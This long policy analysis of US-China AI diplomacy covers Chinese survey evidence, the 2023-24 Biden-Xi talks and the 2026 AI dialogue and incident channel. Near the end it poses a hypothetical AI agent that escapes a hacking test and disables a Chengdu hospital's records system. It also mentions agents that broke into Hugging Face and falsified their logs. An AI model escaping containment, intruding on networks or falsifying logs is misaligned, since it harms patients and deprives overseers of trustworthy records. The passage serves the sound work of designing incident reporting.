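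The main question was whether Chinese policy towards the United States should become more or less assertive. Myrick and Wang scored answers from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more") and compared the two groups' averages. The difference was tiny, and one at least as large would occur by chance about 90 percent of the time if the articles had no effect (p = 0.9). Respondents who read about polarisation were less likely to think that American parties agree with each other, so they had taken in what they read. But they did not expect the United States to become significantly weaker, less active abroad or less assertive towards China.

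This is some reassurance that reports of a divided Congress would not by themselves make the Chinese public demand a harder line in AI talks. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese people or officials would trust an American promise. The articles focused on disputes over subjects such as race, climate and policing rather than policy towards China, on which the two American parties were then fairly united. Myrick and Wang warn that Chinese leaders' expectations might change if the parties divided over China itself. By 2025, the parties' voters, at least, had done so. A Chinese official who sees that Democrats are much keener than Republicans to cooperate with China has good reason to ask whether the next president will keep an agreement.

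Myrick and Wang also used a database of news reports to compare how eight rivals of the United States, including China, behaved towards it and towards other countries after the Capitol attack. Their behaviour towards the United States became slightly more hostile for about ten days, mostly through critical statements. This supports the view that Beijing can mock American politics for a domestic audience without changing its policy, although the data covered only 60 days after the attack.

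### Can surveys in China be trusted?

Chinese survey respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys?* compares direct questions with list experiments, which make it harder to identify what any one person thinks. In a list experiment, one group might see three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a statement of support for the Party. People report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 percent support the Party. In the actual study, more than 90 percent expressed support when asked directly, while the list experiments yielded estimates of 50 to 70 percent.

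Other researchers disagree about the size of the problem. Hickel's commentary *Support for government in China* cites list experiments that found 62 percent trust in national leaders and 66 percent confidence in the national government, but also an older one in which the list format lowered reported trust by only 4 points. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* uses surveys by Pan and Xu to argue that Chinese citizens hold varied opinions, some critical of government policy, and will share them despite the risk.

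Experiments are less vulnerable to this problem than ordinary polls because they compare groups. Suppose fear adds 20 points to a leader's approval in every group. If true approval is 40 percent without UN mediation and 50 percent with it, the survey will show 60 and 70, and the 10-point effect will still be correct. The comparison fails if the information given to one group changes how honestly its members answer. Someone who reads that the leader has appealed to China's peaceful identity may recognise an official slogan and give the safe answer. Quek and Johnston's respondents disapproved of a leader who gave in to American threats, so they were willing to criticise some conduct, although it is probably safer in China to call a leader too soft than too aggressive.

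Fear of giving the wrong answer matters more when a survey touches on the state's authority, as Lundgren and Tallberg's did, so it seems less likely to explain the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) describes an Edelman survey in which 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Chinese leaders therefore probably face less public pressure to slow AI than American leaders do.

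### Equality with the leader in AI

An agreement to slow AI development can look like a commitment by China to stay behind. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. The essay also urged Washington to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips, arguing that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. The next day the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and on 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported.

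Guo was rejecting a slowdown that would preserve America's lead. He also said all parties should work together on AI. His reported remarks do not make clear whether China would accept equal limits on both countries, and such limits are hard to define when one side has better access to chips. In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

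American restrictions may also make the Chinese public less willing to cooperate. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* reports experiments in which reminders of American protectionism substantially reduced Chinese support for free trade. If the same happens with AI, new chip controls just before a meeting would make it politically harder for Beijing to attend. Asking each public to consider the other side's view might not help. According to a University of Hong Kong summary, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found in parallel experiments in China and the United States that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened.

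As of September, the Chinese government had not publicly set out an agenda for the new talks, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published by a Tsinghua University research centre. This is awkward for a government that must not seem to accept American terms. Beijing can partly offset the problem by describing the talks in its own words. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but on 28 September Guo spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and presented it as part of building a wider relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

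### What Chinese AI firms want protected

Chinese firms want better chips, foreign customers and freedom from American sanctions. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and American officials accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The commerce ministry denied the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that when American officials threatened sanctions, the ministry called the threats a form of "AI hegemony". Beijing has defended the firms in public, so it would find it embarrassing to accept inspections that let Americans examine how they train their models.

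Publishing a model also makes incidents harder to report, because its developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies or switch them off. The developer might therefore not know about an incident that its government had promised to report. But these firms may not keep publishing their best models. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out that rising training costs make closed models more tempting and that more powerful open models are riskier to release. If more firms close their models, incident reporting will become easier to organise and one Chinese objection to safety rules will weaken.

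### Who speaks for China

Several bodies have a claim to AI diplomacy. The foreign ministry has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke alongside the UN's deputy secretary-general at a conference in Xi'an in August 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The commerce ministry handles trade disputes and complaints about sanctions. DigiChina's contributors describe two further international plans from the summer of 2026, one on governing AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services, and one on cooperation in AI development from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Outsiders cannot see how far these parallel initiatives reflect rivalry between the bodies or a division of labour.

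The choice of venue favors some of these bodies over others. At the UN, the foreign ministry negotiates the text and usually focuses on votes and principles. In trade talks, the commerce ministry has more influence, and it has reason to link AI safety to tariffs and chips. The science ministry has a larger role at summits with a technical agenda, and one of its vice-ministers represented China at the first AI summit in 2023. Military uses of AI involve the armed forces, which answer to the Party's Central Military Commission rather than to the civilian ministries. Xi chairs that commission and also leads the Party, so a leaders' meeting is the best venue for binding all of these bodies at once.

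Beijing would still need an office to carry out a leaders' promise. To warn Washington about a runaway AI agent, that office would need information from a company, technical advice and permission to share a weakness with a rival. The Ministry of State Security is likely to be cautious about sharing weaknesses. Its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political security, and he described American AI as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. Xiao argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about the risks while governments make the decisions. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. A contact point in a Chinese security agency might control secrets well but send warnings slowly, while one in a regulator might get facts from companies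 sooner but lack the authority to share them.

### Why Beijing wants both the UN and Washington

Xi (2026) made China's most authoritative public case for its approach in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for AI that always remains under human control and for measures to prevent a loss of control. He also said countries should recognise the UN's important role and oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security, an apparent reference to American technology restrictions. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 states, and he welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In his answer of 28 September, Guo called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and then advocated a central role for the UN.

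These positions are compatible because the two venues offer Beijing different benefits. At the UN, China can appeal to the many governments that have no leading AI company and resent being left out. Only Washington can relax American export controls or warn Beijing about an American model that has escaped. A meeting with the US president also shows the Chinese public that the two countries deal with each other as equals. Observers disagree about which benefit matters most to Beijing.

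The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) argues for taking Beijing's concern about AI risk at face value, though the institute campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and would need China's help to get one. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, because the Party also uses "control" for political control and for reliance on domestic technology. Chen's essay supports her caution, since a state can sincerely fear AI mainly as a threat to its own rule.

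Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders paid little attention to safety while their models lagged, but that now that these models are near the frontier, China needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether this change is opportunistic. The timing is also consistent with real concern, since a country with more powerful models has more to fear from them.

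International status could bring Xi support at home. Tan, Steinberg and McDowell (2021) used survey experiments in China to study economic leadership, and argue in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* that leaders gain public support when they expand their country's global role. Founding an AI organisation may bring the same support, but only if other countries treat it as important. Schaefer sees the organisation as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI, though she wants to see more of them join before she believes it is working.

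The last explanation is that Beijing wants relief from export controls. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, combined a call for safety talks with a complaint that Washington treats AI as a contest. In a September article, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That is a much smaller request than lifting existing controls, and it would also help a Chinese leader who only wanted to attend without looking weak.

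China's behaviour could help distinguish these motives. If it fears accidents, it is likely to report them even while chip controls remain, and to test its own models strictly. If it mainly wants relief from the controls, it is likely to delay technical work until Washington offers something on chips. A government that cares most about status or influence would put more effort into leaders' meetings and UN votes than into a contact point out of public view. The evidence on testing is mixed so far. Schaefer expects stricter checks before Chinese firms release models, but in July Lu described China's existing requirements for the underlying models as modest.

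## The Biden-Xi talks of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open the first official bilateral channel on AI risk. It led to one meeting of officials, in May 2024, and a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons that November. The two governments then held no official talks on AI until 2026.

### One sentence at Woodside

The two presidents met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which reports that they affirmed the need to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". They made firmer arrangements on other subjects, setting up a working group on illegal drugs and resuming some military meetings, including the talks on safety at sea. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement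 on AI a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

Beijing was already complaining about chips when the two sides agreed to hold talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) records both the agreement and Xi's protest that the United States was stifling China's technology and depriving its people of their "right to development". Hours after the meeting, Biden called Xi a "dictator", CNN (2023) reported.

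### Two delegations in Geneva

Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. The two governments had announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described talks on how each government understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include chip controls.

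Tarun Chhabra, who oversaw technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. According to the ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, his team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning body, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office.

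The Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Four attendees recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. In the same article, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

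These are recollections from two years later. The Chinese account confirms that Yang's team protested against American restrictions, but it also records that both sides recognised that AI poses risks. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's account mentions.

In public both governments were polite about the meeting, but each added a complaint that was useful at home. A second White House statement called the discussion "candid and constructive" and recorded American concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that Beijing called the exchange professional and constructive, asked for the UN to take the leading role in governing AI, and objected to American "restrictions and pressure". A Geopolitechs commentary suggested that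 the American complaint was meant for a domestic audience in an election year. The Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) told Chinese readers that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" stood in the way.

### Defending the talks at home

American officials had answered the likely objections before the meeting began. To address fears of concessions, they said that "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation and that the talks would not lead to technical collaboration, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). They also said they would challenge Beijing over its use of AI, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. They promised no concrete results, so nobody could later accuse them of failing to deliver any. They defended the meeting as a way to prevent miscalculation.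 NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes one official as saying that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy".

This defence left the delegation with little to offer China except conversation, because it could not discuss chips or offer joint research. In Putnam's terms, the administration protected itself at Level II (domestic politics) by bringing almost nothing to trade at Level I (the international negotiation).

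Later critics said the talks had achieved too little. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment said former American officials and others were right to be sceptical of official AI dialogue with China, because Geneva had brought no meaningful progress. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel drew on his experience as an American diplomat and complained that past efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or been derailed by unrelated issues. This criticism is easier for a president to bear than a charge of weakness, since he has at least given nothing away, but it gives him little reason to spend time on another round.

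### Why no second round followed

In late August 2024 Sullivan travelled to Beijing for talks with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety. No second round took place under Biden. Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), which calls for joint work on AI safety, confirms that the governments held no formal AI dialogue in the two years after Geneva.

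MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political officials. The choice of Yang partly supports their explanation. Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing had passed over its arms control department, which handles global negotiations on AI, and inferred that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington. But officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also attended, and the two Americans leading their delegation held policy posts. A mismatch would explain only why the conversation went badly, since both governments could have sent different people the next time.

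Export controls explain more. The Chinese accounts of Woodside, Geneva, the August talks and Lima all complain about American restrictions on technology, and Washington ruled out any bargain over them. Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) reported that Sullivan again promised to keep the controls during the August trip. Beijing could therefore expect another round to bring more American proposals and no relief from the controls. The controls did not make agreement impossible, since China accepted the idea of a second round in August and the nuclear statement in November while they remained in place.

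Sullivan's visit came only ten weeks before the American election, and Chinese officials had good reason to wait and see who would be president. Geopolitechs wrote after Geneva that Beijing and Chinese companies had little confidence in American regulation, because Congress had passed no AI law and the future of Biden's executive order on AI depended on the election. But the election does not explain why nobody arranged a meeting in June or July, and it did not stop the two governments from planning a call between military commanders.

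The talks lacked an agenda, though there were subjects the two governments could have discussed. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, a month before Geneva, and found strong overlap even on a practical matter such as how much users should be able to learn about an AI system. But the governments had not agreed which subjects to take up, and they had no officials whose job was to prepare them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this missing support "bureaucratic scaffolding".

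A second meeting probably never took place because Beijing had little reason to hurry while chips were not up for negotiation, nobody was responsible for setting a date, and the election then took up the remaining time. Better-matched delegations might have made one more useful, but would not have made it happen.

### The nuclear sentence

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words, except that the leaders "stressed" the need. A few hours later the ministry published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese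 and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), with a fuller paragraph on AI that matched an American line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. China had never made the nuclear statement before, according to NPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but readers can tell that it concerns AI because both governments put it in their paragraph on the subject. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, even though a faulty warning could mislead the person making that decision.

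The sentence is not a treaty either. The published texts are separate, unsigned summaries of a conversation, although Werbach (2025) wrote in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Biden and Xi "signed an agreement". The texts include no way to check compliance and no duty to meet again. Biden's successor was free to drop the statement. When reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he replied "No, obviously not", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

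A narrow statement was possible because it required so little of either side. Sullivan told the same reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that the two countries had to start with basic principles. As far as is known, neither military had to change its plans, so the statement probably passes the test of agreement but not the test of changed behaviour. China could accept it without sharing American fears of runaway AI or dropping its complaints about chips. A wider process would have required regular meetings and technical information, and would have reopened the dispute over export controls. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reported that Beijing was also avoiding broader nuclear commitments.

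Even so, GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported resistance before the two sides agreed on the sentence in Lima. A reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. That text came from a conference on military AI, not from the AI summit held in Seoul the same year. Sullivan would not explain the change and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside. Beijing may have preferred to agree to the principle in person with an American president rather than in a text that many governments had negotiated. But the Seoul text also dealt with military AI more generally, so China may have objected to other parts of it.

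The setting helped Xi at home. In the Chinese account, he met Biden "upon request", so Chinese readers would understand that the Americans had asked for the meeting. Biden also went to Xi's hotel. Sullivan explained that the two leaders were taking turns as host, but the arrangement also suited a government that insists on equal treatment.

### The timing of Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima eleven days after Trump won the election, while both were attending the annual meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. They had met at the same event in California a year earlier, and their meeting before that, in Bali, was also in November. American presidential elections are held in early November, so a meeting on the usual schedule would have come after the vote whoever had won. That is a simpler explanation for the timing than Biden waiting until voters could no longer punish him.

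The timing also suited Biden, who NPR reported was trying to secure gains in the relationship before Trump took office. Xi could allow him a modest success while telling the next administration that China was ready to work with it. But there is no sign that the White House held back a text finished earlier in the year. Reports of Chinese resistance suggest that Beijing caused any delay, and the administration had been willing to publicise the Geneva talks in the middle of the campaign.

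The agreement carried little political risk for Biden at home, because an opponent who attacked it would have had to argue against human control of nuclear weapons. The timing lowered that risk further, since Biden would not face voters again. But it had a larger effect on the agreement's value, because a president with two months left in office could not follow it up.

### A channel without an office or a calendar

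Sullivan said in Lima that officials "get their direction from the top". Leaders who took an interest could therefore agree on a sentence that their officials had failed to settle for months. But when the leaders were busy or about to leave office, nobody else had a duty to arrange the next round. No meeting was scheduled and neither leader had promised a date, so the talks could lapse without a public quarrel or a political penalty at home for breaking a promise.

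Without a secretariat, the two governments also lacked a shared record of what they had agreed. China's account of the August talks mentioned a second round, but the American account did not. An American official who wanted to hold Beijing to a second round in the autumn of 2024 would therefore have had to cite the Chinese account.

The other channels from Woodside did better. By the Lima meeting, the White House credited China with controlling 55 dangerous drugs and precursor chemicals and with making arrests, and both governments welcomed the resumed military meetings. The comparison is imperfect because police already knew how to pursue drug traffickers and the maritime talks were decades old. Those talks were interrupted in 2022, but officials had an existing arrangement to resume. Trump's officials inherited no agenda or date for AI talks in January 2025, and the two governments did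 not agree to restart them until he visited Beijing in May 2026.

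## The Trump-Xi dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In May they agreed to restart official talks. In September they announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel, a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November, by the American account, they also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. The two countries' chief economic negotiators were in charge of all this, so they handled AI alongside tariffs and soybeans.

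### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, listed coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. His wording sounded more definite than Guo's, because a protocol is an agreed procedure and Guo had announced only a dialogue.

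The two governments described the rest of the summit differently too. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Asia Times (2026) reported that by July the plan was to discuss frontier model risks and intellectual property protection during Xi's September visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. This account made the talks easy to defend in China, where an American request could be taken as proof of Chinese strength. China had described the 2024 Lima meeting in the same way.

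The first exchange took place in New York just before Xi arrived, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to a state television report carried by Wallstreetcn (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) also lists tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement on the agenda. On AI, officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

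On 21 September Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported. Officials had therefore settled the main result on AI before the presidents met, whereas in Lima the presidents' meeting had come first.

### Two texts for one agreement

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The passages are so similar that negotiators probably worked from a common draft, which makes the few differences look deliberate.

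| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the two sides did | "established" the dialogue | agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
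| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, not a system beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. But the Chinese text uses "AI", and the foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Trump could therefore tell his supporters that Xi had accepted his term, and Beijing could keep using its own without contradicting him. The disagreement had no practical effect because both terms refer to the same technology.

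The two deadlines differ slightly more. An October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, which tied the exchange to the month when China would host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). A December meeting would have missed both. Either version was firmer than the undated second round of 2024.

Each government also placed the AI passage among outcomes its own public would value. The White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) does not mention coal. Its list opens with a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", so Chinese readers first learned that Washington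 had treated their country as an equal.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Different meanings of "incident" could do harm, unlike different names for AI. If Washington counted the copying of an American model and Beijing did not, American officials would wait for a notice that their Chinese counterparts did not think they had to send.

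### What Bessent offered in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two governments wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Testing was new to the agenda, as neither September text had mentioned it, and was close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended.

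Bessent's speech contained no promise to limit AI, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* pointed out. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and had since told CBS that he did not oppose them, provided they did not leave America second to China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was warmer, saying that cooperation might not solve every problem but that no problem could be solved without it.

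American specialists expected little from the next round. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had hoped for a mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander considered that too ambitious for the next phase and preferred frequent meetings between technical experts from the relevant agencies.

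### How an incident channel would work

The company that runs an AI agent is usually the first able to see what the agent has done, so a warning between governments has to start with that company. That is why Triolo put mandatory company reporting first. Without it, a government might learn of a breach from the press or the victim. A company's lawyers would often have good reason to advise silence, since a prompt report is also an admission.

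Someone must then decide which reports to pass on. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce many more notices, including some about harmless break-ins. That would give officials practice, but each notice would also reveal a weakness, and the recipient could start ignoring notices if too many were trivial. Chan's threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, so officials would first use it in a crisis.

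Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will probably report research incidents, and perhaps an attack by criminals on its territory, but it is very unlikely to report an attack it carried out itself.

Each country also needs someone to receive the notice. Triolo suggested that each assign technical staff to the channel, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. Sisson added that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need a way to reach their own leaders as well as each other.

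Protecting sensitive information is probably the hardest part of the design. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect what they share. A useful warning may have to describe a vulnerability in someone's network or a capability that a company has not made public. The last element of the design is a reply, because a government that sends a warning and hears nothing cannot tell whether the other side has understood it, lost it or begun to prepare a response.

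By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had a political agreement to build the channel, two senior officials responsible for it and a forum to negotiate the details. The September texts and the reported parts of Bessent's speech do not specify an office, a threshold, a time limit for a notice or a reply, or how information would be protected. Triolo's comments suggest that company reporting, the first step in the process, was also unfinished.

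### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The records system fails and the hospital turns ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in the United States, and to them it looks like an American attack on the hospital.

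With a working channel, the company notices the breach, stops the agent and reports to a designated American office, as the law requires. The office confirms that the hospital's systems are down, which meets both Triolo's threshold and Chan's. If the agent had only read a staff directory, the breach would have met only Triolo's. The office then sends a first notice with the time of the break-in and the internet addresses involved. The notice also states that no government agency directed the agent and that the company has shut it down. The hospital can block those addresses and begin to recover, and Beijing has a reason to wait before retaliating.

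The hospital also needs to know how the agent got in. But American hospitals may run the same software, and a full description of the flaw would show Chinese intelligence how to break into them before the software was fixed. The American office could send a fix without explaining how the agent got in, or withhold the details for a few days while the manufacturer repairs the program. Either might be reasonable, but if the two governments had not agreed on the practice beforehand, Chinese officials could easily take the missing details for concealment.

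The Chinese office would confirm that it had received the notice, say whether the intrusion had stopped and ask for the agent's logs. It would have to consider that the notice might be false, since a government could use the channel to pass off a failed attack as an accident. The logs would be imperfect evidence, both because the sender supplies them and because the agent may have falsified them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did. An honest company could therefore hand over misleading logs without knowing it. Trust in the channel would have to come mostly from earlier notices proving accurate.

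If the hospital were in Ohio and somebody had built the agent on a downloadable Chinese model, the Chinese developer might know nothing about it. The hospital's staff would notice first, and Washington would use the channel to ask Beijing for help finding the culprit. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as admissions, and a government that receives a question needs enough authority over its companies to get an answer.

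### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. The White House had not yet issued its own account when the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported on the meeting in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

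Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day, but his wording varied. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he adds that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would apply to a drone choosing its own target, whereas the last would allow a general to approve an invasion and then leave every later decision to machines.

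VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may have accepted the principle during the talks and left it out of the Chinese account, perhaps because the armed forces would have had to approve a published text. Or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military commitment. In Lima, Xi had accepted human control over nuclear weapons, which makes the American version plausible but does not confirm it.

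Trump's own remarks were even vaguer. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet at the summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to an understanding between two leaders. This is also the distinction most likely to appeal to conservative voters who dislike giving up control to international bodies.

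Leaving the understanding unwritten limited the political risk for both leaders. Trump could announce a result without sending anything to the Senate or limiting any American company, and Bessent could insist that it had "nothing to do with competition". Xi gave American negotiators no written commitment to cite against his generals. Neither military had to change its plans beforehand. In September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

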